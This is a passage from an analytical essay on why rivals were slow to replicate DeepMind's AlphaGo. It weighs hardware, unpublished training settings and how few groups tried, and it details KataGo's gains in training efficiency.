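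Computing power still can't explain the 75 days before the project started, or the time spent writing and redesigning the software. Tencent's engineers had thousands of idle servers, and their program, PhoenixGo, was playing professionals online a little over three months after the paper. Ample hardware shortened the wait to months rather than years, but neither company reduced it to the few weeks that the computation required.

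The argument is weaker still for the earlier race to match AlphaGo Lee. The first AlphaGo's published training comes to about 5 GPU-years, including an allowance for its self-play games. Tencent, which had its own cloud computing business, still took 11 months to reach AlphaGo Lee's level. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Lee for several months on hardware it never described, and that version's value network learned from games played with search, so it could have needed much more computing power than the first AlphaGo. But Tencent's program was still an early demo when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

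## The case that unpublished details set the pace

Facebook and Tencent had plenty of hardware and still took months to catch up. Perhaps both companies lacked information. DeepMind never released the code or weights of any version of AlphaGo. It described AlphaGo Lee and Master long after they had played, and its papers left out settings needed to reproduce the program. On this view, rivals spent most of the delay rediscovering by experiment what DeepMind already knew.

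### What DeepMind published, and when

| Date | What DeepMind made public | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2016 | *Nature* paper on AlphaGo Fan | Code and weights |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo Lee's match in Seoul | How it differed from AlphaGo Fan |
| January 2017 | Master's identity | Its design and training |
| 18 October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero paper, with short accounts of AlphaGo Lee and Master | Some search settings, the number of machines playing games, code, weights |
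| December 2017 | Preprint on AlphaZero, including its hardware | Some search settings, the number of past games used in training, code, weights |
| 7 December 2018 | *Science* paper on AlphaZero, with pseudocode | Working code, weights |

Rivals waited 19 months for an account of AlphaGo Lee, which came in the AlphaGo Zero paper. There, Silver and colleagues revealed that AlphaGo Lee's value network had learned from the full program's own games, an early form of AlphaGo Zero's learning loop.

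The nine-month wait for an account of Master probably slowed rivals more. Master already had the network design that gained about 1,200 Elo over AlphaGo Lee's in DeepMind's tests. A group that had copied the 2016 paper perfectly by the summer of 2017 would have had none of that gain. Part of the design was already public, though. Residual blocks came from published work on image recognition, and Silver and colleagues note that another researcher, Cazenave, was trying a version of them in Go at the same time. His network reached amateur dan level, but it only predicted moves and learned only from existing games.

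The 2019 case study *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* claims that DeepMind also withheld the network architecture. This is wrong for AlphaGo Zero, whose paper lists every layer.

The pseudocode of December 2018, copied in *Pseudo code of Alpha Zero* (erenon, 2018), is a simplified program of a few hundred lines that covers self-play, the tree search and training. It gives the main numerical settings, but the network and the rules of each game are empty placeholders. It also leaves out resignation and the method for running many playouts at once.

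Matthew Lai, who worked on AlphaZero, gave his personal opinion on a chess programming forum about why DeepMind had not released the program's real code. He wrote in *Alphazero news* (IanO, jp and matthewlai, 2018) that the code was closely tied to Google's internal systems, so releasing it would take a lot of work and add little scientific value. He thought the ideas and algorithms were what mattered, and that others could easily replicate them from the pseudocode.

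### The settings that replicators had to guess

Tian and colleagues compared the training details of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and ELF OpenGo, and marked the ones that DeepMind's papers had left unspecified or ambiguous. These are the main gaps:

| Missing detail | ELF OpenGo's choice | What DeepMind later revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration constant in the search | 1.5 | AlphaZero's starts at 1.25 and grows, on a different scale |
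| Virtual-loss constant | 1.0 | Nothing |
| AlphaZero's replay buffer | 500,000 games | 1,000,000 games |
| AlphaGo Zero's self-play hardware | 2,000 GPUs | Nothing |
| Temperature for the recorded move probabilities | 1 for every move | The same, in AlphaZero |

The exploration constant, $c_{\text{puct}}$, multiplies the bonus for moves that the search has rarely tried. If it is too low, the search settles on the first move that looks good. If it is too high, the search wastes playouts on bad moves and can't look far ahead along good ones. In the invented three-move position from earlier, a constant of 1 sent the next playout to B, the move with the best average. A constant of 5, the value published for AlphaGo Fan, would send it to C, the move with the worst average. A poor constant also harms training, because the network learns to imitate the search.

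The pseudocode showed that AlphaZero's "constant" actually grows with the number of visits $N(s)$ to a position:

$$C(s) = \log\frac{1 + N(s) + 19652}{19652} + 1.25$$

After the 800 playouts of a self-play move, $C$ is 1.29, so a fixed constant would have worked almost as well in training. The growth matters in long searches, because AlphaZero could run about 960,000 playouts in a one-minute search for a Go move, which raises $C$ to 5.16. This growth solves a problem that the developers of Leela Chess Zero, the chess project based on Leela Zero's code, had noticed. Their program often stuck to one move in large searches, according to the project's blog, Lc0 (2018).

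Virtual loss is needed when several threads search the same tree at once. Without it, they would all use the same scores and follow the same path. Each thread adds a temporary loss to the moves it is exploring, which makes the other threads more likely to explore different moves. If the loss is too small, the threads duplicate each other's work, and if it is too large, they avoid good moves.

Training draws its positions from the replay buffer, a store of recent games. If the buffer is small, the network can memorise the few games in it, while a very large buffer keeps the network learning from old games that weaker networks played. The AlphaZero preprint gave no buffer size but referred readers to AlphaGo Zero for anything unspecified, so Facebook and Leela Chess Zero both used AlphaGo Zero's 500,000 games.

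A group needs to know how many machines played AlphaGo Zero's games to judge whether it can get enough computing power to copy the program, though the number does not affect how the program works. Without that number, Pascutto first estimated that the work would take one graphics card seven years, then raised the estimate to 1,700 years. Seven weeks after the AlphaGo Zero paper, DeepMind reported using 5,000 TPUs for AlphaZero.

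Temperature affects how the program picks a move and possibly what it records for training. AlphaGo Zero stops picking moves at random after the first 30 moves of a self-play game, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the recorded move probabilities change then too. For three moves with 5, 4 and 1 visits, the record would be (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) if they don't change and (1, 0, 0) if they do. With the second record, the network would learn to give no weight to a move with almost as many visits as the top one. Facebook kept the full proportions throughout, and the pseudocode later showed that AlphaZero did too.

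### Details that misled people

Some of DeepMind's published details led replicators to the wrong setting. Its papers score a loss as −1 and a win as +1. On another page of the forum thread *Alphazero news* (Laskos, Desevac and matthewlai, 2018), Lai explained that AlphaZero's search converts these values to a scale from 0 to 1. Pascutto replied that he had first used 0 to 1 because older programs did, but switched after people pointed to the papers.

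The scale also changes what other numbers mean. The exploration constant of 1.25 becomes 2.5 on the published scale. A move that the search has never tried starts with a value of 0, which means an even game on the published scale but a certain loss on the one AlphaZero used. In the earlier playout example, the search chose the opponent's untried reply E, which scored 0.57, over D, which scored −0.02. If E had started as a loss, it would have scored −0.43, and the search would have chosen D. AlphaZero's search was therefore slower to try new moves than a reader of the papers would have expected.

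Another misunderstanding affected chess. The AlphaZero preprint by Silver and colleagues states that the program selects moves in proportion to their visit counts, but doesn't mention that this stops after 30 moves. Leela Chess Zero therefore kept some randomness throughout each training game. Pascutto thought this randomness explained why the program rated drawn endgames as winnable, because in training one side eventually made a random blunder and lost. Go programmers were less likely to make this mistake because the AlphaGo Zero paper gave the 30-move limit.

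### What DeepMind gained from tuning

The best evidence for the value of unpublished settings comes from DeepMind. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how the team tuned AlphaGo's search. At first the team tested one setting at a time, playing 1,000 games for each value, which took 6.7 hours on 400 GPUs. At that rate, testing five values for each of six settings would have taken 8.3 days. That is about 9 GPU-years, more than twice the 4 GPU-years that DeepMind reported for training AlphaGo Fan's networks.

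The team switched to Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts the win rate for untried combinations of settings and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The procedure then tests the combination with the largest expected improvement, adds the result to the model and repeats. This method needed only 50 games per test.

| What DeepMind tuned | Gain |
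|---|---|
| Search settings, in two rounds before the Lee Sedol match | 94 and 103 Elo |
| Time allocation for that match, compared with a fixed 30 seconds per move | 66.5% wins, or about 119 Elo |
| Four versions of the fast player that generated training games | 300, 285, 145 and 129 Elo |

The tuned values were very different from those the team had chosen by hand. Some settings depended on each other so strongly that adjusting them one or even two at a time would not have found the best combination. The textbook *Learning to Play* makes the same general point about programs of this type. As AlphaGo improved, tuning also shifted weight from rollouts to the value network, which eventually led the team to abandon rollouts.

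DeepMind tuned AlphaGo Zero's search in the same way, using a network from a preliminary training run, and tuned it again before the 40-day run. A rival therefore started without the tuned search settings or the trained network that DeepMind had used to find them.

Most of these gains were measured in games between nearly identical programs, which tend to exaggerate differences in strength. Even at face value, the two rounds of search tuning add up to about 200 Elo, a third of the published gap between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee. That is a useful advantage, but a rival could get about as much by doubling its playouts.

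### Facebook's tests

Tian and colleagues tested several of the missing settings, which gives some idea of the cost of a wrong guess. For virtual loss, they took their finished prototype and played each value against the default of 1:

| Virtual loss | Win rate against the default | Difference in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22% | −220 |
| 0.2 | 37% | −92 |
| 0.5 | 49% | −7 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 0 |
| 2.0 | 32% | −131 |
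| 3.0 | 36% | −100 |
| 5.0 | 30% | −147 |

The worst virtual loss setting lowered playing strength by 220 Elo, about as much as halving the playouts, but it was easy to avoid. A value of 1 is the obvious first choice because it counts the game each thread is exploring as a loss, and half that value did almost as well. Testing such a setting also takes fairly little compute because it needs only matches with a trained network.

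The exploration constant takes more computing power to test because it affects what the network learns. Tian and colleagues ran a shortened training run for each of three values and measured the networks against the prototype. A value of 1.5, which they had already picked in preliminary experiments, was clearly the best. They first cut the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, after 290,000 training steps. At the speed of ELF's main run, reaching that point takes about three days on 2,000 GPUs, or 17 GPU-years. A group with a few graphics cards could not have run this comparison at full size to find the missing value.

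In a 12-hour comparison that Facebook ran with small networks of 5 blocks and 64 channels, AlphaZero's training procedure beat AlphaGo Zero's by 100–0. This only weakly supports the claim that unpublished details set the pace, because DeepMind had described the better procedure in December 2017, before Facebook's project started, and the team still tried the older one first.

### Lessons that were in no paper

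Other problems appeared only when people ran the system. DeepMind had published its resignation rule, which set the threshold so that fewer than 5% of resigned games were winnable. Facebook used the same 5% target, but at the start of its final run Black still resigned too early. Never resigning would have been worse, because it wastes computation on decided games and fills the training data with endgames, when the network has more to learn from the opening and middle game.

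Test matches between networks could also give biased results. If a server requests 1,000 games and stops when the first 400 finish, the sample will contain too many short games, and a network that wins quickly but loses slowly will look better than it is. Facebook's server had to correct for this and for machines that failed during a match.

Training could also go wrong at the start, because a network trained on too few games quickly memorised them. Facebook split its buffer into 50 queues and required at least 200 games in each, so training could not begin with fewer than 10,000 games.

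Copying DeepMind's numbers could also be risky. AlphaGo Zero generated 7 games for every training step and AlphaZero 30. Facebook's system needed about 10, so a team that aimed for AlphaGo Zero's ratio might have generated too few games.

Working code from DeepMind would have shown how it handled many of these problems. Tian and colleagues don't record how many days each one took, but the problems together plausibly took up several weeks of Facebook's four months.

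### Why the missing settings explain only part of the delay

The order of events is hard to reconcile with the strong form of this explanation, in which rivals had to wait for DeepMind's details before they could catch up. Fine Art was beating Ke Jie regularly by February 2017, eight months before DeepMind described AlphaGo Lee. ELF OpenGo came out in May 2018, seven months before the pseudocode, and by then Leela Zero was probably at or near superhuman strength. In chess, Leela Chess Zero beat its first grandmaster in April 2018, using several settings that its developers later found differed from AlphaZero's.

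The exact values also mattered less than they seemed to. ELF beat top professionals 20–0 even though its exploration constant of 1.5 was probably well below AlphaZero's on the same scale, its buffer was half the size, and it didn't use the growing constant at all. After the pseudocode appeared, the Lc0 project quickly added the missing options but warned that most would probably have no immediate benefit, because new networks had to be trained with them first.

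Good guesses still take time, and nobody knows how quickly Facebook would have finished with a complete list of settings. But for a well-equipped team, missing details can explain only weeks or a few months of work. They can't explain the time before a project began.

With AlphaGo Zero's weights, Leela Zero would have been superhuman in the week of its release, and the public would not have had to wait until May 2018 for a superhuman program. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* estimates that code and weights together would have made replication cheaper by several orders of magnitude. But weights are the product of training, so having them would have spared rivals the computation as well as the guesswork. Their absence therefore supports the computing-power explanation as much as it supports this one.

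### Others had found a similar loop

Researchers outside DeepMind also had the central idea of AlphaGo Zero. Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber developed a method called Expert Iteration for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In this method, a tree search improves on a network's moves, the network learns from the search, and the better network guides the next search. The AlphaZero preprint acknowledges that this "AlphaZero-like policy iteration" improved on the best previous results in Hex.

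Anthony and his co-authors presented the work at a conference on 4–9 December 2017. Researchers submit papers to such conferences months in advance, so they almost certainly had the method before DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. Three people had therefore worked out a similar loop without DeepMind's paper, so the algorithm itself was probably not the obstacle.

The Hex result could not show whether the loop would reach superhuman strength in Go when started from random play on a full-size board. Success in one game doesn't guarantee success in another, and Hex had no equivalent of Lee Sedol or AlphaGo to measure the program against.

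### Knowing that it works

DeepMind's most useful disclosure was that a program can learn Go well without human games. Earlier evidence suggested otherwise. Silver and colleagues cite two Go programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, that learned from self-play and reached only a weak amateur level. Other research had also suggested that such training might cycle, with the program forgetting old lessons as it learned new ones. Before October 2017, a research manager would have had good reason to refuse a request for a thousand chips to try this approach.

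The paper removed that doubt by reporting that training had progressed smoothly, without the expected instability, and by giving the number of games needed. Pascutto published his code a week later, and PhoenixGo was playing professionals by the end of January.

Knowing that a method works also helps people find their mistakes. An error in Facebook's loss function stalled its program at amateur dan level. A team that didn't know about AlphaGo Zero could easily have concluded that self-play had reached its limit, as it seemed to have done for NeuroGo and RLGO. Facebook's team knew the method could go much further, so it had reason to look for a bug. Leela Zero's volunteers had the same reassurance while their program was still playing terribly.

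AlphaGo's public matches had done something similar for the earlier method. Tencent began considering a Go program the day after DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, and AlphaGo's win in Seoul then showed that this kind of program could beat a top professional.

DeepMind's secrecy probably delayed rivals most when it hid the existence of a result. DeepMind submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper more than six months before *Nature* published it. If the company had announced the result on submission, rivals could have started up to six months earlier. A list of search constants would probably have saved them much less time.

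## The case that too few groups were trying

Facebook published a strong Go program in November 2015 but didn't start work on ELF OpenGo until 2018. A shortage of chips or a missing search setting can't explain the delay before the project began. Perhaps rivals took so long mainly because few groups with the people and machines to match DeepMind wanted to try.

The number of groups matters because the delay ends when the first one succeeds. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each serious group has a 30% chance of matching AlphaGo within a year. With $n$ independent groups, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

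$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^n$$

If each group independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51% with two groups and 97% with ten. Adding real groups raises the chance by less because they aren't independent. They read the same papers and can all get stuck on the same problem.

### What a company stood to gain

Winning at computer Go paid little. The first prize at AI Ryusei in December 2017 was 300,000 yen, then about $2,700. At the illustrative price of $3 per GPU-hour, ELF OpenGo's full 16-day training run would cost about $2.3 million, roughly 850 times as much. A company needed another reason to compete, such as publicity or research.

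Most of the publicity went to whoever was first. In January 2016, Popular Science's *An Ancient Board Game Sparks New Rivalry Between Google and Facebook* reported that the two companies had announced Go results within 24 hours of each other. Google's program had beaten a professional, while Facebook's had finished third in a monthly online tournament for programs. After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol that March, rivals could no longer be the first to beat a top professional.

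DeepMind also had far more people working on the problem. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written just before the Seoul match, Brundage put AlphaGo's team at 15 to 20 people and Facebook's at one or two. He argued that AlphaGo was less surprising given this effort and the hardware behind it. About a year earlier, specialists in game AI had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go. By the same reasoning, rivals who made no such effort would progress slowly.

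Chinese companies still had a reason to compete. Yang described Fine Art as part of Tencent's race with Baidu and Alibaba to develop AI, which the Chinese government was encouraging. According to Sixth Tone, the head of the Chinese Go Association said Golaxy's match with Ke Jie was partly meant to show off the country's AI technology. The first rival to beat world champions regularly came from China, which fits the view that motive mattered.

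### Counting the field

Tournament entry lists show who was competing, but the number of entrants varied widely between events, so combining several lists gives a better count. For 2017, the results site computer-go.info lists 18 entrants at AI Ryusei, 12 at the World AI Go Open and between two and six at each online tournament on KGS.

Game AI Forum's *18th Computer Olympiad, Go* lists seven programs for 2015. *Hundred and fourteenth KGS Computer Go Tournament* adds four, and computer-go.info's *2015 CGF Open*, which covers a Japanese event, adds six. Crazy Stone, DarkForest and the still-secret AlphaGo bring the total to at least 20. Many were personal projects. Hiroshi Yamashita had been developing Aya since 1995, according to programmers' notes collected by NUTN, a university in Taiwan. Ray's author was a student who had taken up Go programming in 2014.

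The UEC Cup in March 2017 had 29 or 30 entrants, including programs from Tencent and Facebook. *AI RYUSEI Tournament 2017, December 9-10* (2017) lists 20 programs and their developers. Eleven each appear under one person's name, and only four appear under a company's name or with a company as partner: Tencent, Tianrang, HEROZ and Tripleize.

By mid-2018 there were at least 14 Go programs. Eleven entered Tencent's tournament that June, according to Bonobo in the forum thread *“Tencent World AI Weiqi Competition” June 23 + 24, 2017*, whose title gives the wrong year. The other three, PhoenixGo, DeepZenGo and Minigo, appear in Tian and colleagues' survey of similar programs.

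| Date | Programs counted | With company backing | With large-scale hardware and the aim of matching DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2016 | At least 20 | 2: AlphaGo and DarkForest | None, as AlphaGo was still secret |
| March 2017 | 29 or 30 | At least 2: Fine Art and DarkForest | Probably 1: Fine Art |
| Mid-2018 | At least 14 | At least 6: Fine Art, PhoenixGo, ELF OpenGo, Golaxy, Minigo and Raynz | 2 to 5 |

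"Company backing" means a company other than the developer's own business supplied staff, money or machines. The last column is partly guesswork because Tencent never disclosed Fine Art's hardware. In mid-2018, PhoenixGo and ELF OpenGo clearly qualified, and Fine Art, Golaxy and Minigo may have. Leela Zero had the same aim but relied on volunteers' computers.

The totals don't show that the field shrank after 2017, because they come from different kinds of events. The last column is more informative. For most of the period when rivals were trying to match AlphaGo Lee, Tencent may have been the only group with both the necessary hardware and the aim of matching it.

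### Facebook's long pause

DarkForest began in May 2015, when Yuandong Tian asked his intern Yan Zhu if he wanted to build a Go program. Synced's *Ready, Set, Go! Meet Yuandong Tian* (2017) describes this as a "crazy idea", because Tian's main field was computer vision and he had barely played Go. Zhu's internship ended in August and Tian carried on alone. A former Facebook engineer later helped him run the search on many GPUs.

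This tiny team did well at first. Tian and Zhu report in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (2015) that DarkForest reached a stable 5 dan on KGS once they added tree search, which put it about level with Zen, DolBaram and Crazy Stone. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, publicly praised the work and mentioned that Tian sat about 20 feet from his desk, so Facebook's management knew about the project when DeepMind announced AlphaGo.

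According to Tian's *A simple analysis of AlphaGo* (2016), DarkForest had a strong policy network but lacked AlphaGo's value network and fast rollouts. In December 2015 Tian borrowed a substitute for the rollouts from the open-source program Pachi, and two months later he had partly reproduced AlphaGo's version. In DeepMind's tests, removing the value network lowered AlphaGo's rating by about 470 Elo, so adding one was an obvious way for Facebook to try to improve DarkForest.

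In March 2016, DarkForest came second to Zen at the UEC Cup. It then lost to Kobayashi Koichi despite receiving three handicap stones, according to records at CWI, a Dutch research institute. Facebook released DarkForest's code in June, and others used it. *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017), for example, describes a system built with it that suggests moves to human players.

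Facebook entered DarkForest in the UEC Cup again in March 2017, but by then Fine Art and DeepZenGo were well ahead. Tian had moved on to other research. He and another intern had built a program that won a competition in the shooting game Doom, and he was now using mathematics to study why neural networks learn as well as they do. Synced calls this his "new focus and long-term goal".

When the AlphaGo Zero paper came out in October, Tian (2017) wrote that the new program was simpler than its predecessors and needed much less computing power. He may have been thinking of the four TPUs it used in matches, since he and his colleagues later described its training as beyond most researchers' means. But if he also thought that training needed little computing power, the expected demand for it probably doesn't explain why Facebook waited until about January to start.

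Facebook returned to Go mainly to support research, and beating DeepMind had little to do with it. In *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*, Tian and Zitnick (2018) say they wanted an open-source system that could teach itself to play at professional level or better, and hoped it would inspire other research. Facebook's *FAIR open-sources new ELF OpenGo data set, research, and insights* (2019) also presents the program as a tool for researchers. Such a tool would be useful whether it arrived in 2017 or 2018, so Facebook had no strong reason to hurry.

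This is the best single case for the view that too few groups were trying. The same company, with the same lead researcher, left its Go program far behind for well over a year, then produced a superhuman one in about four months with more people and up to 2,000 GPUs. However, the AlphaGo Zero paper appeared between the two efforts and gave the later team a much better method to copy, so its speed can't be credited to staffing and hardware alone.

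### Minigo and AQ

Google could have repeated DeepMind's work more easily than any other company, since it owned both DeepMind and the TPUs. Yet Minigo, the replication by Google employees outside DeepMind, was a side project. Its README describes it as "an independent effort by Go enthusiasts", with some computing resources from Google, and makes clear that it isn't a DeepMind project. Minigo grew out of MuGo, a program Brian Lee had written based on the first AlphaGo paper.

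The slides for *Minigo*, a talk by Andrew Jackson and Josh Hoak of Google, list "We love Go!" as their first motive. They also thought players would want to study the games, and wondered whether AlphaGo Zero's results could be replicated. Google itself had little to gain from catching up with its own subsidiary.

AQ shows how far a very small effort could get. The AI Ryusei list names Yu Yamaguchi as AQ's only developer. In August 2017, a member posting in the thread by kris called it a fairly new Japanese program that used deep learning, and it lost to the Chinese program Tianrang in the first round at Ordos. A year later, it beat ELF OpenGo in the preliminaries of Tencent's tournament and reached the last four, then lost 3–0 to Fine Art. It finished ahead of Leela Zero.

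Those results are a rough guide at best. People entered some of the moves by hand and made mistakes, and AQ's author reportedly tripled his computing power for a game against Leela Zero. But Tian and colleagues also judged AQ and Minigo to be about as strong as Leela Zero. Once DeepMind's method was public, a rival evidently didn't need a team of 15 or 20 people.

### Many entrants, few resources

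About 30 programs entered the UEC Cup in 2017, which suggests that interest was not so low. Programmers also adopted new methods quickly. Yamashita (2016) reported in *UEC cup 1st day result* that all of the top eight programs except perhaps DolBaram used deep convolutional networks at the UEC Cup in March 2016, less than two months after the AlphaGo paper. When the UEC Cup ended a year later, the organisers of AI Ryusei started a replacement because they saw computer Go becoming more popular.

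Most entrants lacked powerful hardware. At the 114th KGS tournament, the machines ranged from a single processor thread to a cluster with 80 cores. Each of the four programs in *Hundred and fifteenth KGS Computer Go Tournament* ran on one machine. DeepZenGo, one of the strongest programs of 2017, had four GPUs at the UEC Cup. DarkForest's largest version used 64 GPUs, while the largest AlphaGo that DeepMind tested used 280 GPUs and 1,920 CPUs.

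Some developers did find more support. pookpooi (2017), in *Ichiriki Ryo 7p will play against bots JueYi and DeepZenGo*, wrote that the South Korean government was helping DolBaram switch to deep learning and that Crazy Stone's developer had taken on an assistant. Neither program caught up with Fine Art. The number of entrants is therefore weak evidence of how many could have matched DeepMind, and an individual with four GPUs may have failed to do so for reasons other than a lack of interest.

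### Telling low interest from high cost

A lack of competitors may itself be a result of the cost of entry. Suppose a group expects a benefit $B$ from success, thinks it has a probability $p$ of succeeding, and would have to spend $C$. It has reason to compete only if:

$$pB > C$$

A group may decide not to try because the benefit is small, success is unlikely or the cost is high, and a list of the groups that did try doesn't show which reason kept the others out. Distinguishing these reasons requires looking at groups for which the cost was low, or at a change in cost large enough to affect who tried.

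Large technology companies offer the best evidence on whether too few groups were trying, because they already had the machines. Facebook let DarkForest fall behind in 2016 and 2017. Baidu, which was competing with Tencent in AI, isn't on the list of entrants for AI Ryusei or for Tencent's 2018 tournament. Alibaba isn't on either list, though Sixth Tone reported that it had a Go program by April 2018, so a company missing from the lists may still have had a program.

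Microsoft is a clearer, though much older, case of a company turning the idea down. In *Go at Facebook*, Kierulf (2015) recalls trying and failing to persuade the company to start a computer Go project before he left in 1999. But no known method could have produced a professional-level program then, so Microsoft may have thought the chance of success too small.

Many companies could have afforded to copy the first AlphaGo. Its published training and self-play come to about 5 GPU-years, or roughly $130,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. That excludes failed experiments and salaries, which would have cost much more. Experienced people were scarce, and DeepMind's team included David Silver and Aja Huang, who had both worked on Go programs during their doctorates. However, Fine Art succeeded even though Liu Yongsheng started with little knowledge of computer Go, so a company determined to build a Go program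 could acquire the expertise.

Leela Zero, PhoenixGo and ELF OpenGo all began within about three months of the AlphaGo Zero paper, although its method needed far more computation than the first AlphaGo's. If hardware costs had kept groups out, the paper should have attracted few new ones. It had made success much more likely and the software simpler, which evidently mattered more to these groups than the extra computation. Volunteers and idle servers also kept the cost down for Leela Zero and PhoenixGo.

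Low interest therefore explains well why large companies were absent in 2016 and 2017, but it does little to explain why individual programmers took so long, since they were keen but lacked machines. Internal records of why companies rejected Go projects would be a stronger test. If managers at Facebook or Baidu refused requests for GPUs because of the price, the shortage of competitors resulted largely from computing costs. If nobody requested GPUs, the shortage was a separate cause of the delay.

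## Whether so much computation was needed: KataGo

Facebook used about 74 GPU-years of computing to train its final ELF OpenGo network. In June 2019 David Wu, of the trading firm Jane Street, finished a slightly stronger one after about 1.4 GPU-years. His program, KataGo, also started from random play and learned only from its own games. The large amount of computation used for superhuman Go in 2018 was therefore due mostly to the method that DeepMind had published and others had copied, and not to the game itself. But rivals would have struggled to reduce the computation as much in 2017, because two of Wu's six main changes had not yet appeared and no known program had combined the others in self-play.

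### Two runs in 2019

Wu released KataGo at the end of February 2019, 16 months after the AlphaGo Zero paper. He had trained it for seven days on up to 35 V100 GPUs, or at most 0.7 GPU-years. According to KataGo's training history, the result was close to Leela Zero's network 130 and "just barely superhuman". Leela Zero had reached that network by early May 2018, so this supports Pascutto's claim later that month that his program had surpassed humans.

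The figure of 1.4 GPU-years comes from a second run, in May and June 2019, about 20 months after the AlphaGo Zero paper. It lasted 19 days, used at most 28 V100 GPUs and produced 4.2 million games. Wu began with a small network, as Leela Zero had. He trained each larger network on the same games as the smaller one and switched to it once its predictions were as accurate.

| Network | Last day in use | GPU-years so far | Elo compared with ELF OpenGo | Wu's description |
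|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 blocks, 96 channels | 0.75 | 0.04 | −1,276 | Strong or top amateur |
| 10 blocks, 128 channels | 1.75 | 0.10 | −850 | Strong professional |
| 15 blocks, 192 channels | 7.5 | 0.5 | −329 | Superhuman |
| 20 blocks, 256 channels | 19 | 1.4 | +76 | Superhuman |

The GPU-years are calculated from the number of GPUs that Wu reports for each stage. KataGo played like a strong professional after less than two days on about 20 GPUs, and was superhuman after about half a GPU-year. ELF took 49 GPU-years to become superhuman in its final run. At an illustrative price of $3 per GPU-hour, KataGo's 19 days would cost about $37,000, compared with $1.9 million for ELF.

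The June run overtook the February one after three and a half days, on slightly less hardware. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* attributes this to major bug fixes and minor optimisations, and the training history also mentions much better settings. In about four months, one developer had more than halved the computation needed to reach the same strength, partly by correcting his own mistakes. Facebook had similar trouble with its first attempts. Early replications probably needed more computation partly because their developers were doing something for the first time.

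### Where the factor of fifty comes from

The calculation is simple because both programs used V100s:

$$\frac{2000 \text{ GPUs} \times 13.5 \text{ days}}{27 \text{ GPUs} \times 19 \text{ days}} = \frac{27{,}000}{513} \approx 53$$

GPU time also depends on how efficiently each team's software used the chips, so Wu also compared the number of network evaluations, weighting each by the size of the network. This again gave a factor of about 50. It slightly understated KataGo's advantage, because he counted every evaluation as if it were for a full-size board, although at least half of KataGo's games were on smaller ones.

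KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF with equal playouts. Wu also ran two 400-game matches with equal thinking time, in which ELF had 16,000 playouts per move. KataGo won 246 games at 9 seconds per move and 254 at 7.5 seconds. Its lead therefore held up in longer searches and when the programs had equal time instead of equal playouts.

The published figures show roughly where KataGo saved computation. ELF played about 17 million games before it reached its final network, four times as many as KataGo. It ran 1,600 playouts per move, while KataGo averaged about 400 for most of its run, another factor of four. KataGo also played many games with small networks, so its 4.2 million games needed about as much computation as 2.4 million with the full-size network, a factor of 1.7. These three factors multiply to about 28. Smaller boards and more efficient software could plausibly account for the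 remaining factor of two.

Wu also estimates that KataGo learned about ten times as efficiently as Leela Zero. This figure is much rougher, for reasons that pull in different directions:

- Some of Leela Zero's training data was no longer online, so Wu had to fill in part of its cost by interpolation.
- He didn't count the cost of the games that Leela Zero's volunteers generated with Facebook's networks, which makes Leela Zero look cheaper than it was.
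- He compared strength at equal playouts, which favours Leela Zero's final 40-block networks over KataGo's 20-block one.
- Bugs slowed the first part of Leela Zero's run, which makes KataGo's early advantage look larger than the methods alone would have made it.

Wu calls the comparison conservative, and the uncounted games and larger networks support him.

### How KataGo learned more from each game

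Wu made six main changes. Four of them could apply to other games, and two are specific to Go.

#### Varying the number of playouts

Self-play has to teach the network which moves are good and who is winning. A 200-move game provides 200 searches to learn moves from but only one result. Searching less on each move would let a program play more games, which would help the network judge who is winning, but short searches teach it little about which moves are good.

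KataGo avoids the compromise by searching some moves thoroughly and others quickly. For most of the June run, it gave a random quarter of the moves a full search of up to 1,000 playouts and the rest a fast search of up to 200. It recorded only the fully searched positions for training. Fast searches omitted the random noise that encourages exploration, so that the program played those moves as well as it could.

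Suppose a program has enough computing power for 200,000 playouts. With 1,000 playouts on every move, it can play one 200-move game, which gives it one result and 200 searched positions. With KataGo's mixture, a game takes 80,000 playouts, so the program can play two and a half games and record 125 searched positions. It gets 150% more results but 37.5% fewer positions. In Wu's tests, the mixture beat fixed limits of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 600 playouts.

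#### Forcing playouts, then removing them from the record

Wu noticed that even with AlphaGo Zero's exploratory noise, a good unexpected move could go undiscovered, because the network's first evaluation of it was often poor and the search then abandoned it. KataGo guarantees every move that the search has tried at the root a minimum number of playouts:

$$n_{\text{forced}} = \sqrt{2\,P\,N}$$

$P$ is the move's prior probability after the noise, and $N$ is the total number of playouts so far. A move with a prior of 2% is guaranteed two playouts out of the first 100 but only about six out of 1,000, so a bad move takes up a smaller share of the search as $N$ grows.

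Most of these moves are bad, and AlphaZero's method would train the network to imitate every playout spent on them. KataGo therefore adjusts the playout counts before training. It keeps the most-visited move's count unchanged and subtracts up to $n_{\text{forced}}$ playouts from each of the others, as long as the ordinary selection formula would not have chosen that move anyway. It then drops any move left with a single playout. This lets the search explore widely without teaching the network to propose bad moves.

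#### Letting the network see the whole board

Each convolutional layer combines information from a small patch of the board, so information about a distant fight has to pass through many layers. In KataGo's smallest network, the convolutions can carry information at most 14 points, which is not far enough to cross a 19-point board. Larger networks can carry it all the way across, but they have to use many of their layers to do so.

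Wu added global pooling to two or three blocks of the network. It takes the average and maximum of some channels over the entire board and uses them to adjust the other channels at every point. This is particularly useful in Go because of ko, a rule that forbids a player from immediately recapturing a stone if this would repeat the previous position. The player first has to make a threat elsewhere that the opponent must answer, so the right move in one corner can depend on the threats available in another.

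#### Predicting the opponent's reply

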